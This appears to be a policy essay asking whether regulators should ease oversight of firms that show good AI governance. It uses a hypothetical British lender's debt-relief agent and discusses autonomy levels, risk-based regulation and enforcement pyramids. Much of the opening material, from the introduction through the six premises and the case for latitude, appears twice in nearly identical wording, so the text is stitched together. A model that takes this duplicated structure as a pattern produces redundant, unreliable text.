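# Should Regulators Give AI Deployers More Latitude for Demonstrated Good Governance?

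## The proposal, its terms and the argument for it

Governments regulate banks, hospitals and insurers because a badly run one can hurt people who had no way of judging it beforehand. Some regulators and scholars propose that when such a firm uses artificial intelligence, how strictly it is overseen should depend partly on how well it governs that AI. A firm that can show good governance would face fewer inspections or lighter approvals, or could let its AI act with less human review. Other firms would face ordinary oversight or something stricter.

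The idea is older than AI agents and belongs to what scholars call responsive regulation, meaning enforcement that becomes stricter or milder depending on how the regulated firm behaves. The UK government defended its Regulators' Code, a set of guidelines for how officials deal with businesses, partly on the ground that regulators could then concentrate on firms that break the rules. The law firm HSF Kramer, in *UK new regulators code now in force* (2014), told financial institutions to expect "an interesting and encouraging read", but noted that a regulator may depart from a provision if it has evidence for doing so and records its reasons. In the UK government's *Regulatory Futures Review* (2017), a group of regulators went further and proposed "a very light touch" for businesses that do the right thing. They called this "regulated self-assurance" or, for publicly funded services such as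 schools and hospitals, "earned recognition". The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates the conduct of Britain's financial firms, has since adopted a version, promising in its *Strategy 2025–2030* to supervise firms less intensively if they are "demonstrably seeking to do the right thing". None of these commitments was specifically about AI agents.

### The lender and its agent

A British consumer lender, for example, might use an AI agent to handle requests for payment relief from borrowers who cannot make their next payment. An AI agent is an AI system that chooses its own steps towards a goal and acts through tools. This one reads the borrower's message, looks up the account and compares the case with the lender's hardship policy. It then chooses an option, such as a month's pause, smaller instalments over a longer term or a waived late fee, changes the record and writes to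 the borrower. The agent might refuse relief to a borrower who deserved it, and she might then fall into arrears. It might also grant her a generous pause during which interest keeps running, leaving her owing more than she can manage.

The lender is a deployer, an organisation that uses an AI system in its own activity. It did not build the underlying model. It would also be the deployer under the EU's AI Act, but *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (Reed, Austria and colleagues, 2026) reserves "deployer" for the company that adapts a model for a particular trade and calls a firm like the lender a "user".

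How much the agent does alone can vary a great deal. Sheldon Mills (2026), in *The Mills Review*, a study of AI in consumer finance that he led for the FCA's board, describes this by the role left to the human. He takes his five roles from Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*. At the lender's relief desk they would look like this:

1. Operator: an employee handles the request and asks the agent for help with parts of it, such as a summary of the account.
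2. Collaborator: employee and agent work out a repayment plan together, each taking some of the steps.
3. Consultant: the agent leads, and asks the employee for guidance along the way.
4. Approver: the agent prepares the whole arrangement, and the employee signs off the key steps.
5. Observer: the agent grants or refuses relief by itself, within limits the lender fixed beforehand, and the employee watches the results.

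(In his executive summary Mills casts the AI as the consultant, recommending while the human decides. In his fuller account, as in Feng and colleagues, the consultant is the person.)

Feng and colleagues argue that autonomy is a design decision, separate from capability. A developer can make even a very capable agent check with a person before every step, which is why a regulator could grant or withhold autonomy. Safin and Balta (2026), in *Autonomy and Agency in Agentic AI*, use "agency" for a separate matter, what the agent is able to act on. They rank actions partly by how hard they are to undo. A pending note on a borrower's account is easy to reverse, but a missed payment that the lender has already reported to a credit agency is not, even if a person signed the report. Safin and Balta also argue that autonomy and agency constrain each other, since an agent that nobody is checking should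 be able to act on less.

Mills judges that the FCA's existing powers work well up to the consultant stage but come under pressure at the approver and observer stages. The approver stage is also less safe than it sounds, because an employee who signs off hundreds of arrangements a day may stop reading them. Feng and colleagues list this rubber-stamping as an open problem.

### What the lender would get, and what it would have to show

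Latitude means any easing that a regulator grants. For the lender, it might be an inspection every three years instead of every year, a short notification instead of full approval when it changes the agent, a waiver of some rule, or a smaller fine after an honest mistake. It might also be permission for staff to observe the agent's decisions instead of approving them. These forms of latitude affect the borrower very differently. Fewer inspections leave all her protections in place on paper, but letting the agent refuse her without human review changes her own position without anyone consulting her.

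In exchange, the lender offers demonstrated governance, meaning evidence that it identifies, controls, monitors and corrects the risks of its AI. Reed and colleagues find much the same four stages in all the regimes they compare, which cover online content, data protection and finance as well as the EU's AI Act. At the relief desk, the lender would identify risks by writing a list of the ways the agent could harm a borrower, such as by missing a mention of illness in a rambling email. Its controls might include a hard block on reporting missed payments to credit agencies. To monitor the agent, staff could re-decide a random sample of cases each week and compare refusal rates across groups of customers. To show that it corrects problems, the lender would keep a record of the faults it found, the borrowers it repaid and the settings it changed.

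Inspectors seldom watch any of this happen. They see governance signals, such as a certificate, an audit report, a policy or the name of a responsible manager. Some signals made for AI already exist. *Deontic Policies for Runtime Governance of Agentic AI Systems* (2026) discusses AIUC-1, a certification standard for agents whose auditable controls include one against unauthorised actions, and the risk management framework from NIST, the American standards agency. Feng and colleagues propose an "autonomy certificate". A third-party assessor would test an agent and certify the highest level of autonomy at which it will operate, and the certificate would lapse if the developer changed the agent's tools or surroundings. The FCA could learn from such a certificate that the lender's agent stops for approval, but not whether the employee reads what she approves.

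### Other ways of deciding how strict to be

Under uniform rules, every firm meets the same requirements. Risk-based regulation sets stricter requirements for more hazardous activities, whoever carries them out. Fry (2025), in *An Overview of the Risk-based Model of AI Governance*, traces its popularity to Britain in the 1990s, when ministers wanted to answer complaints of over-regulation. Drawing on the legal scholars Julia Black and Robert Baldwin, she lists its tasks: deciding who or what is at risk and how much risk is tolerable, assessing the risk, sorting it into categories, and tying the categories to the regulator's resources. The EU's AI Act, the best-known example for AI, bans some uses, imposes many duties on "high-risk" ones and barely regulates most others. Fry objects that nobody can calculate the likelihood or size of the harm from some AI systems, so the categories rest on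 guesswork.

With performance-based regulation, strictness follows measured results. *A Three-Pillar Governance Framework for Safe and Trustworthy AI Agents* (2026) contains a version of this for firms' internal use, in which agents gain authority in stages as they show reliable performance. The proposal examined here, by contrast, rewards the way a firm is run, and can do so before many results are in. (Management-based regulation, which requires every firm to plan its own risk controls, is a further relation, but it need not reward the firms that do it well.)

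The differences show up when a well-managed deployer runs a high-hazard agent, or a badly managed one runs a low-hazard agent. Suppose one lender has excellent controls and an agent that denies borrowers relief on its own. Another has no records, no monitoring and nobody in charge, but its agent only tells borrowers where to find the relief form.

| Approach | Well-run lender, dangerous use | Badly run lender, harmless use |
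|---|---|---|
| Uniform rules | Same rules as everyone | Same rules as everyone |
| Risk-based | Strict, because a wrong refusal can ruin a borrower | Light, because little can go wrong |
| Performance-based | Light while wrongful refusals stay below a ceiling, strict above it | Light, because there is hardly any harm to count |
| Latitude for governance | Lighter than the use would otherwise attract | Ordinary or stricter, until it mends its controls |

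Applied literally, the last row is absurd, because inspectors would closely supervise a chatbot that directs people to a form while an agent that can push people into arrears ran with little supervision. In a workable version, hazard has to set the range of latitude available, and governance has to determine where a firm falls within it. *Separating Capability from Permission* (2026) similarly holds that the more autonomy an organisation allows an agent, the stronger the governance justification it needs. Britain's data protection regulator already does something similar with penalties. In the enforcement policy that Reed and colleagues quote, strong accountability arrangements count in a firm's favour, but the regulator can still use its heaviest powers immediately in a serious or high-risk case. Firms or uses that receive the same degree of latitude form a tier.

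The badly run lender still deserves some attention because its agent may not stay harmless. An update could give the agent write access to accounts, and a firm that keeps no record of what its agents can do might not notice. A regulator that looked only at the present hazard would miss this, though many regulators probably consider more than that. Fry finds no agreed definition of "risk-based" and describes regulators sorting firms as well as activities, so some may already be giving credit for good management without calling it that.

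### Six premises

Whether borrowers would stay at least as safe under latitude depends on several claims, any one of which could be false even if the others are true.

1. Regulators can escalate credibly. The lender must expect bad conduct to bring something worse than ordinary oversight, or good conduct earns it little. The regulators behind the UK government's review accepted this, writing that earned recognition also requires adequate enforcement against firms that wilfully misbehave.
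2. The prospect of latitude improves conduct. Some lender that would have left its agent unwatched builds proper monitoring because it wants the reward.
3. Better governance means less harm. The monitoring has to lead to fewer wrongful refusals, and not merely to better minutes of the meetings about them.
4. Regulators can tell real governance from staged governance. A lender that wrote its policy the week before the inspection should not pass.
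5. Regulators will withdraw latitude when they should. That includes the awkward case where the lender has since dismissed its relief team, and withdrawal means that borrowers in trouble wait weeks for an answer.
6. All this holds for AI agents. A firm may have governed its staff and its older software well for decades and still not know what its agent will do next.

Not every version of the proposal needs all six claims. Even if the prospect of latitude changed nobody's behaviour, the regulator could gain by moving inspectors from well-governed lenders to careless ones. This targeting version doesn't need the claim about incentives, but it depends even more on the claim that regulators can spot staging. If they can't, inspectors will stay away from the lenders that put their effort into appearances, leaving borrowers worse off than if the regulator had picked its visits at random.

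Nor does any premise have to hold perfectly. The comparison is with what the same number of officials could achieve by other means.

### The case for latitude

Regulators have limited staff, so supervising well-run lenders takes time away from supervising bad ones. The FCA regulates about 42,000 firms and looks into around 100,000 cases a year, and until now it has also written a detailed two-year supervisory programme for each of the largest firms. The UK government's review estimated that more self-assurance and earned recognition would save about £120 million a year, or 11% of the combined budgets of five large regulators. This was a rough estimate based on the reviewers' judgement, and they warned that the savings at individual regulators could be well above or below it. They also saw most of the money as a way to absorb budget cuts already under way, so the estimate is not evidence that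 inspectors would spend more time at careless firms.

Regulators also know less than the firms do. The lender can find out where its agent fails, but the FCA would have to guess and then base a rule for every firm on that guess. Reed and colleagues doubt that regulators know, or can learn, enough about how firms use autonomous AI to prescribe the controls, and expect regulators to rely on firms to devise their own. Microsoft funded the research, which is relevant because the advice is to rely more on companies.

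## The proposal, its terms and the argument for it

Governments regulate banks, hospitals and insurers because a badly run one can hurt people who had no way of judging it beforehand. Some regulators and scholars propose that when such a firm uses artificial intelligence, the strictness of its oversight should depend partly on how well it governs that AI. A firm that can show good governance would face fewer inspections or lighter approvals, or could let its AI act with less human review. Other firms would get ordinary oversight or something stricter.

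The idea is older than the technology and belongs to what scholars call responsive regulation, in which enforcement becomes stricter or milder depending on how the regulated firm behaves. The UK government defended its Regulators' Code, a set of guidelines for how officials deal with businesses, partly by arguing that it would let regulators concentrate on firms that break the rules. The law firm HSF Kramer, in *UK new regulators code now in force* (2014), told financial institutions to expect "an interesting and encouraging read", but noted that a regulator may depart from a provision if it has evidence for doing so and records its reasons. In the UK government's *Regulatory Futures Review* (2017), a group of regulators went further and proposed "a very light touch" for businesses that do the right thing. They called this "regulated self-assurance" or, for publicly funded services such as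 schools and hospitals, "earned recognition". The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates the conduct of Britain's financial firms, has since adopted a version, promising in its *Strategy 2025–2030* less intensive supervision for firms "demonstrably seeking to do the right thing". None of these commitments was specifically about AI agents.

### The lender and its agent

A consumer lender in Britain might, for example, use an AI agent to handle requests for payment relief. An AI agent is an AI system that chooses its own steps towards a goal and acts through tools. Borrowers who cannot make their next payment write to ask for a month's pause, smaller instalments over a longer term, or perhaps a waiver of the late fee. The agent reads each message, looks up the account, compares the case with the lender's hardship policy, picks an option, changes the record and writes to the borrower.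 A borrower who deserved relief may be refused and fall into arrears, or she may get a generous pause during which interest keeps accruing and end up owing more than she can manage.

The lender is a deployer, an organisation that uses an AI system in its own activity. It did not build the underlying model. The EU's AI Act would also class the lender as a deployer, but *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (Reed, Austria and colleagues, 2026) calls a firm like this a "user" and keeps "deployer" for the company that adapts a model for a particular trade.

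How much the agent does alone can vary a great deal. Sheldon Mills (2026), in *The Mills Review*, a study of AI in consumer finance that he led for the FCA's board, describes this by the role that remains for the human. He takes his five roles from Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*. At the lender's relief desk they would look like this:

1. Operator: an employee handles the request and asks the agent for help with parts of it, such as a summary of the account.
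2. Collaborator: employee and agent work out a repayment plan together, each taking some of the steps.
3. Consultant: the agent leads, and asks the employee for guidance along the way.
4. Approver: the agent prepares the whole arrangement, and the employee signs off the key steps.
5. Observer: the agent grants or refuses relief by itself, within limits the lender fixed beforehand, and the employee watches the results.

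(In his executive summary Mills casts the AI as the consultant, recommending while the human decides. In his fuller account, as in Feng and colleagues, the consultant is the person.)

Feng and colleagues argue that autonomy is a design decision, separate from capability. A developer can make a very capable agent check with a person before every step, which is why a regulator could grant or withhold autonomy. Safin and Balta (2026), in *Autonomy and Agency in Agentic AI*, use the term agency for a separate matter, what the agent is able to act on. They rank actions partly by how hard they are to undo. A pending note on a borrower's account is easy to reverse, but a missed payment that the lender has already reported to a credit agency is not, even if a person approved the report. Safin and Balta also argue that autonomy and agency constrain each other, since an agent that nobody is checking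 needs to have less agency.

Mills judges that the FCA's existing powers work well up to the consultant stage but come under pressure at the approver and observer stages. The approver stage is also less safe than it sounds, because an employee who signs off hundreds of arrangements a day may stop reading them. Feng and colleagues list this rubber-stamping as an open problem.

### What the lender would get, and what it would have to show

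Latitude means any easing that a regulator grants. For the lender, it might be an inspection every three years instead of every year, a short notification instead of full approval when it changes the agent, a waiver of some rule, or a smaller fine after an honest mistake. It might also be permission for staff to observe the agent's decisions instead of approving them. These measures affect the borrower very differently. Fewer inspections formally leave all her protections in place, but letting the agent refuse her without human review changes her own position without her having been asked.

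In exchange, the lender offers demonstrated governance, meaning evidence that it identifies, controls, monitors and corrects the risks of its AI. Reed and colleagues find much the same four stages in all the regimes they compare, which cover online content, data protection and finance as well as the EU's AI Act. At the relief desk, the lender would identify risks by listing in writing the ways the agent could harm a borrower, for instance by missing a mention of illness in a rambling email. The controls might include a hard block on reporting missed payments to credit agencies. To monitor the agent, staff could re-decide a random sample of cases each week and compare refusal rates across groups of customers. As evidence of correction, the lender would record which faults staff found, which borrowers it repaid and what it changed afterwards.

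Inspectors seldom watch any of this happen. They see governance signals, such as a certificate, an audit report, a policy or the name of a responsible manager. Some signals made for AI already exist. *Deontic Policies for Runtime Governance of Agentic AI Systems* (2026) discusses AIUC-1, a certification standard for agents that includes an auditable control against unauthorised actions, and the risk management framework of NIST, the American standards agency. Feng and colleagues propose an "autonomy certificate". A third-party assessor would test an agent and certify the highest level of autonomy at which it may operate, and the certificate would lapse if the developer changed the agent's tools or its surroundings. The FCA could learn from such a certificate that the lender's agent stops for approval, but not whether the employee reads what she approves.

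### Other ways of deciding how strict to be

Uniform rules set the same requirements for every firm, while risk-based regulation sets stricter requirements for more hazardous activities, whoever carries them out. Fry (2025), in *An Overview of the Risk-based Model of AI Governance*, traces the popularity of the risk-based approach to Britain in the 1990s and to complaints there of over-regulation. Drawing on the legal scholars Julia Black and Robert Baldwin, Fry lists its tasks: deciding who or what is at risk, deciding how much risk is tolerable, assessing the risk, sorting it into categories, and tying the categories to the regulator's resources. The EU's AI Act, the best-known example for AI, bans some uses, imposes heavy duties on "high-risk" ones and leaves the rest with light duties or none. Fry objects that nobody can calculate the likelihood or size of the harm from some AI systems,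 so sorting them into categories is guesswork.

With performance-based regulation, strictness follows measured results. *A Three-Pillar Governance Framework for Safe and Trustworthy AI Agents* (2026) contains a version of this for organisations' own use, in which agents gain authority in stages as they show reliable performance. Latitude for good governance rewards the way a firm is run, and a regulator can grant it before many results are in. (Management-based regulation, which requires every firm to plan its own risk controls, is a further relation, but it need not reward the firms that do it well.)

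The differences appear when a well-managed deployer runs a high-hazard system, or a badly managed one runs a low-hazard system. Suppose one lender has excellent controls and an agent that decides on its own to refuse borrowers relief. Another has no records, no monitoring and nobody in charge, but its agent only tells borrowers where to find the relief form.

| Approach | Well-run lender, dangerous use | Badly run lender, harmless use |
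|---|---|---|
| Uniform rules | Same rules as everyone | Same rules as everyone |
| Risk-based | Strict, because a wrong refusal can ruin a borrower | Light, because little can go wrong |
| Performance-based | Light while wrongful refusals stay below a ceiling, strict above it | Light, because there is hardly any harm to count |
| Latitude for governance | Lighter than the use would otherwise attract | Ordinary or stricter, until it mends its controls |

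A workable version of the proposal has to let hazard set the range of latitude and let governance move a firm within it. Applied on its own, the last row would have the absurd result that inspectors closely supervised a chatbot that directs people to a form, while an agent that can push people into arrears ran with little supervision. *Separating Capability from Permission* (2026) similarly argues that the more autonomy an organisation allows an agent, the stronger the governance justification it needs. Britain's data protection regulator already does something similar with penalties. Under the enforcement policy that Reed and colleagues quote, strong accountability arrangements count in a firm's favour, but the regulator can still use its heaviest powers immediately in a serious or high-risk case. Firms or uses that receive the same degree of latitude form a tier.

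The badly run lender still deserves some attention because its agent could become harmful. One update could give the agent write access to accounts, and a firm that keeps no record of what its agents can do might not notice. A regulator that looked only at the present hazard would miss that risk. Many regulators probably look at more than hazard, though. Fry finds no agreed definition of "risk-based" and describes regulators sorting firms as well as activities, so some may already give credit for good management under another name.

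### Six premises

Whether latitude would leave borrowers at least as safe as they were depends on six claims.

1. Regulators can escalate credibly. The lender must expect bad conduct to bring something worse than ordinary oversight, or good conduct earns it little. The regulators behind the UK government's review accepted this, writing that earned recognition also requires adequate enforcement against those who wilfully misbehave.
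2. The prospect of latitude improves conduct. Some lender that would have left its agent unwatched builds proper monitoring because it wants the reward.
3. Better governance means less harm. The monitoring has to lead to fewer wrongful refusals, and not merely to better minutes of the meetings about them.
4. Regulators can tell real governance from staged governance. A lender that wrote its policy the week before the inspection should not pass.
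5. Regulators will withdraw latitude when they should. That includes the awkward case where the lender has since dismissed its relief team, and withdrawal means that borrowers in trouble wait weeks for an answer.
6. All this holds for AI agents. A firm may have governed its staff and its older software well for decades and still not know what its agent will do next.

Some versions of the proposal don't need all six claims. Even if the prospect of latitude changed nobody's behaviour, the regulator could still gain by moving inspectors from well-governed lenders to careless ones. This targeting version doesn't need the claim about incentives, but it depends even more on the claim that regulators can spot staging. If they can't, inspectors will stay away from the lenders that put their effort into appearances, and borrowers could be worse off than if the regulator had picked its visits at random.

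Nor does any premise have to hold perfectly. The comparison is with what the same number of officials could achieve by other means.

### The case for latitude

Regulators have limited staff, so time spent inspecting well-run firms is unavailable for badly run ones. The FCA regulates about 42,000 firms and assesses around 100,000 cases a year, and when it published its strategy it was also setting a detailed two-year supervisory programme for each of the largest firms. The UK government's review estimated that more self-assurance and earned recognition could save five large regulators about £120 million a year, or 11% of the budgets analysed. This estimate rests on the reviewers' judgement, and they warned that the savings at individual regulators could be well above or below it. They also saw most of the money as a way to meet budget cuts the government had already decided on, so the estimate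 is not evidence that regulators would send inspectors to careless firms instead.

Regulators also know less than the firms do. A lender can find out where its agent makes mistakes, but the FCA would have to guess and then base a rule for every firm on that guess. Reed and colleagues doubt that regulators have, or can get, enough knowledge of how firms use autonomous AI to prescribe the controls, and think they may have to rely on firms to devise their own. (Microsoft funded the research, which is relevant because the advice is to rely more on companies.) Latitude would also give lenders a reason to monitor their agents closely. The same paper describes a perverse incentive not to, because close monitoring produces evidence that regulators can later use against a lender, whereas a lender that barely monitors its agent can plead ignorance.

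The pace of change is another argument for the proposal. Developers released more than 20 frontier models while Mills was at work, between late 2025 and July 2026. He also cites METR, a group that evaluates AI models, which measured the longest software tasks that leading models can finish alone about half the time. The length of those tasks, measured by how long they take a person, grew from roughly four minutes in March 2024 to 12 hours in February 2026. A rule written for the agents of March 2024 would have needed rewriting within two years. *The Agentic Regulator* (2025) makes a similar argument about finance, where most controls still amount to validating a model once.

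All three arguments count against detailed uniform rules, but they don't yet show why regulators should reward governance in particular. Risk-based regulation also needs fewer inspectors. A performance-based regulator can cap wrongful refusals and leave the method to the lender, which deals with both the regulator's ignorance and the ageing of its rules. Governance has the further advantage that a regulator can check it before harm appears. A borrower whom the agent wrongly refuses in March may not default until the autumn, and she may never complain, but an inspector can look at the lender's controls in February. Latitude for governance is therefore most useful where results are slow or invisible, though this is also where its third premise, that good controls reduce harm, is hardest to test.

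### The case for uniform rules

The borrower did not choose her lender for its AI governance and cannot see it. Uniform rules give her the same minimum protection wherever she borrowed.

They are also easier to inspect, because the inspector only has to establish whether a person reviewed the refusal. Reed and colleagues criticise the EU's AI Act on this point, saying that compliance tends towards box-ticking that an official can verify without judging quality. For a regulator short of experts that is partly a merit, since the check needs little expertise and a firm can't change the result with a confident presentation. Latitude requires officials to judge quality, and firms can lobby for it and then fight to keep it. It probably also favours large lenders, which can spread the cost of audits and certificates over more loans and would then run a cheaper, unattended agent against smaller rivals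 that still pay people to approve each case.

AI adds a further difficulty because many firms rent their models from the same few suppliers. Mills warns that firms relying on the same models may behave in similar ways, and that the failure of one provider could disrupt many firms at once. Ten lenders might each earn latitude on their own merits, then all start wrongly refusing applicants at once after the same model update. A regulator that assessed each lender separately would have had no reason to deny any of them that latitude.

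Supporters of latitude can reply that equal treatment is partly a fiction. A regulator with 42,000 firms to oversee will inspect some far more often than others under any rulebook, and requiring a person to approve every refusal protects nobody if that person approves them without reading them. The first point applies only to inspections, though. A regulator could choose which lenders to inspect by hazard or by lottery and still hold them all to the same requirements.

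## The enforcement pyramid

The first premise, that regulators can escalate credibly, has a well-developed theory behind it but less evidence. If it is false, a lender could accept light treatment, neglect its agent and, once caught, be no worse off than a competitor that never asked for latitude.

### Enforcement as a repeated game

*Cooperation, Deterrence, and the Ecology of Regulatory Enforcement* (Scholz, 1984) asks why firms that an agency treats leniently don't all take advantage. Some do, and many American workplace safety inspectors could recall a firm that had duped them after its cooperation led them to relax. But agencies commonly go easier on firms they trust, and many of those firms keep complying.

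In each round of Scholz's repeated game, a firm either complies in good faith or evades, and an agency is either flexible or enforces every rule to the letter. Neither knows the other's choice until the round is over. Scholz based two of the four outcomes loosely on Californian pollution cases. In one, the firm and the agency agreed on a change in production that cut emissions by more than the legally required equipment would have. In the other, they fought in court for years. The other two outcomes are hypothetical.

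| | Agency is flexible | Agency enforces to the letter |
|---|---|---|
| Firm complies | Firm pays $2m (r); 100 tons less pollution | Firm pays $4m (s); 125 tons less |
| Firm evades | Firm pays $1m (t); 50 tons less | Firm pays $3m (p); 75 tons less |

If the two meet only once, the firm should evade, because evading saves it $1 million whatever the agency does. The agency should be strict, because strictness gains it 25 tons whatever the firm does. This is a prisoner's dilemma, because they end up in the bottom right corner although both would prefer the top left.

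Repetition can change the result if the agency plays tit for tat, which means being flexible in the first round and afterwards doing whatever the firm did in the round before. Whether this keeps the firm honest depends on how much it cares about later rounds. Let w be the weight it puts on the next round compared with this one. (It combines the ordinary discounting of future money with the chance that there will be a next round at all.) In millions of dollars, the firm then expects:

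- if it always complies: −2 − 2w − 2w² − … = −2/(1 − w)
- if it always evades: −1 − 3w − 3w² − … = −1 − 3w/(1 − w)

Evading saves $1 million now but costs an extra $1 million in every later round, a loss worth w/(1 − w) million dollars today. Complying is therefore better when w/(1 − w) is greater than 1, which means w is above one half. Alternating between evading and complying doesn't pay above that threshold either, because the firm saves $1 million in one round and then loses $2 million in the next by complying while the agency is still punishing it. For other payoffs, with costs counted as negative numbers, Scholz's general condition is that w must exceed both (t − r)/(r − s) and (p − s)/(t − p). This condition also covers a firm that has already evaded and is deciding whether to start complying. Scholz estimated that a typical company, with a cost of capital of about 20%, would have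 a w of roughly 0.8, which is comfortably high enough to make complying the better choice.

Two of his extensions matter for latitude. In a second example, w had to exceed 0.67. When he let the flexible agency accept cheaper methods of reaching the same goal, a 10% saving lowered that threshold to 0.23. This is a good argument for latitude over method, which makes cooperation worth more to the firm without giving up any of the result.

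The other extension counts against a different kind of latitude, less frequent inspection. If the agency takes longer to find out what the firm did, each round is in effect longer and w is smaller. In Scholz's example, a firm's w falls from 0.8 to 0.64 when a round lasts two years instead of one. By the same arithmetic, it would be about 0.51 at three years and 0.41 at four. With the payoffs in the table, a lender rewarded with inspections only every four years would no longer have a reason to comply, unless the FCA learned about its conduct in between from complaints or data. The numbers are only illustrative, but in general, rewarding a firm with fewer inspections weakens the threat that gives it a reason to comply.

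The firm has to trust the agency too. Scholz notes that agencies under public pressure after a well-publicised catastrophe are likely to crack down on everyone, including firms that had cooperated. A lender that expected such a crackdown after the first AI scandal would have less reason to invest in a good record.

### From two settings to many

Braithwaite, in *Convergence in Models of Regulatory Strategy*, gives much the same advice without assuming that firms care only about money. He thinks executives have both a profit-maximising and a law-abiding side, and that either can prevail depending on the situation. Firms will exploit a regulator that only persuades, but one that mostly punishes will alienate managers who wanted to do the right thing and teach whole industries to resist. It also wastes its staff's time, since a punitive mining inspectorate, he writes, "will spend more time in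 court than in mines".

Braithwaite and Ian Ayres developed this into the enforcement pyramid of their book *Responsive Regulation* (1992). As Parker (2021) describes it in *From Responsive Regulation to Ecological Compliance*, the regulator presumes that the firm will cooperate and begins with advice and persuasion. If the firm doesn't respond, the regulator moves to a mild penalty, and escalates further only when the milder measure fails. Once the firm shows that it is willing and able to repair the harm and reform itself, the regulator returns to milder measures and forgives the firm's past conduct. The regulator keeps the most severe sanction, usually loss of the licence, in reserve. The pyramid is wide at the base because advice and persuasion should resolve most cases.

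Suppose the FCA learns that the lender's agent often overlooks an illness mentioned late in a long email, and so refuses relief to borrowers who qualify for it. A pyramid for this case might have six rungs. (The example is an illustration, not the FCA's own procedure.)

1. Advice: a supervisor explains the fault and suggests that staff re-decide a sample of refusals every week. If the lender does this and compensates the borrowers it wronged, the matter ends.
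2. Warning letter: two months later nobody has sampled anything, so the FCA sets a deadline and asks which manager will be responsible for meeting it.
3. Less autonomy: the deadline passes. The FCA moves the agent from the observer stage back to the approver stage, so that a person signs off each refusal.
4. Fine: the logs show employees approving refusals within two seconds of opening them. The lender pays a penalty as well as compensation.
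5. Suspension of the agent: the lender is found to have hidden complaints, and people take over the relief desk entirely.
6. Suspension of the licence: the lender quietly switches the agent back on, and the FCA stops it from making new loans.

If the lender started reading the refusals properly after the fine, and a later sample confirmed it, the FCA would ease the restrictions again.

Tit for tat needs only two settings, but Braithwaite argues that having six makes a regulator's threats more credible. Many regulators have only one serious power, such as taking a television station off the air, and it is so drastic that they could use it only for an extraordinary offence. Firms know this, so the threat does little to deter them. A lender would hardly believe that the FCA might close it down over a badly kept sampling record, but it might well believe that the FCA would send a warning letter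 and then restrict its agent.

Smaller steps also limit the damage from mistakes. Scholz (1997) points out in *Enforcement Policy and Corporate Misconduct* that the agency and the firm can each wrongly read bad faith into what the other does. If the agency responds with an intermediate penalty instead of its harshest one, the two can return to cooperating sooner. Scholz still thinks agencies need big penalties, because the largest credible threat determines how much an agency can get from every firm it bargains with.

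Braithwaite goes further and suggests that the more severe the top of the pyramid, the more a regulator can settle at the bottom. In a study of 96 Australian agencies, he and his colleagues found a group he called "Benign Big Guns", which had enormous powers but hardly ever used them, such as the central bank's power to take over other banks. Braithwaite acknowledges that the study could not measure whether these agencies achieved more than others, and an agency that never uses its power may just be timid. Scholz also cites evidence from American workplace safety that plants improve after a penalty, but that the size of the penalty makes little difference, at least within the usual range of small fines.

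The book contains a second pyramid, which ranks ways of regulating whole industries rather than individual firms. The lowest level is self-regulation, followed by enforced self-regulation, in which firms write their own rules and the state enforces them. The next level is state commands with punishment at the regulator's discretion, and the top level is state commands with automatic punishment. If consumer lenders in general abused their freedom to design controls for agents, the state could move up this pyramid and prescribe the controls for all of them. Braithwaite expects trade associations to press their members to behave in order to avoid that. However, a well-run lender can still lose its latitude because of what its competitors did.

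### What the tests found

In *Testing responsive regulation in regulatory enforcement*, Nielsen and Parker (2009) examined whether regulators escalate and relent in this way. They measured how businesses perceived an enforcement agency's reactions, and its responses to their own reactions, over the course of an investigation. They found little evidence of tit for tat. Where it did happen, there was a small amount of evidence that it improved behaviour and none that it improved attitudes. They also tested a "restorative" version of responsiveness and found clearer evidence that it affected attitudes, but none that it affected behaviour. The rarity of tit for tat is the most worrying finding for the first premise. A regulator can announce an enforcement pyramid and still not escalate, and firms would presumably notice.

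*Coercive vs. cooperative enforcement* (Earnhart and Glicksman, 2015) studied American chemical plants with permits to discharge wastewater. Of the 1,003 plants identified, 267 gave usable answers and 215 had complete data. Each plant got a score from 0 to 7 for how cooperative its relationship with the regulator was, based on questions such as whether the regulator always treated it fairly and whether it had ever appealed to an official's supervisor. Each extra point was associated with roughly a quarter more audits by the plant of its own compliance.

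This result is encouraging for beginning with persuasion, but it doesn't test the pyramid. About 97% of plants called the relationship generally cooperative, so the study mostly compares very friendly regulators with fairly friendly ones. It measures audits, not pollution, though it cites other research in which more audits led to better compliance. Plants that audit diligently may also earn friendlier treatment. Earnhart and Glicksman tested statistically for this kind of problem and didn't detect it, but such tests can miss it in a sample of 215.

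Their survey of earlier research is less favourable to cooperation. Pulp and paper mills complied with water pollution rules significantly less in Canada, where regulators mostly cooperated, than in the United States. A comparison of state programmes against soil erosion found that the best performers tended to be highly coercive. Another study found that cooperation helped much more where rules set a result to achieve than where they prescribed a design. If that carries over to AI, cooperation would suit rules that limit wrongful refusals better than rules that list the controls a lender must have.

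A 2016 review by Schell-Busey, Simpson and colleagues combined studies of what deters corporate crime. They concluded that a mixture of measures has a significant deterrent effect, while single measures have little or none. Consistent inspections, together with some cooperation or education, also looked promising. Braithwaite lists the review on his website as evidence that responsive regulation is effective, which seems too strong. The finding doesn't distinguish a pyramid from the same mixture applied to every firm at once, without escalation. In his 2016 commentary on the review, *In Search of Donald Campbell*, Braithwaite is more careful and says that how to combine punishment and persuasion is still a question for research.

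Jeroen van der Heijden's review, which he summarises in Regulatory Frontlines' *Responsive regulation (4)*, comes closest to assessing whether the whole approach works. Among more than 1,000 articles that cite the book, he found 30 that had directly assessed how responsive regulation performs, covering 24 separate cases. His verdict is "it depends". Responsive regulation did better than the alternatives in eight cases and worse in six, and in the other ten the result was mixed, depended on how officials carried it out, or showed no difference. Half of the favourable cases had no figure for the improvement, and many studies looked at schemes less than five years old.

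Together, these studies make it plausible that persuasion backed by some threat works better than persuasion or threat alone. They give little support to the pyramid's specific sequence of steps, and they don't show that a typical regulator can be relied on to escalate through them.

### Objections

Some regulators lack the pyramid's middle levels. They can write letters and revoke licences but do little in between, which is the weakness the pyramid was meant to fix. Legislators can supply the missing powers. This may be easier than usual for AI agents, because a regulator can reduce their autonomy by degrees. A lender that would fight for years against losing its licence may accept having to approve its agent's actions instead of only observing them.

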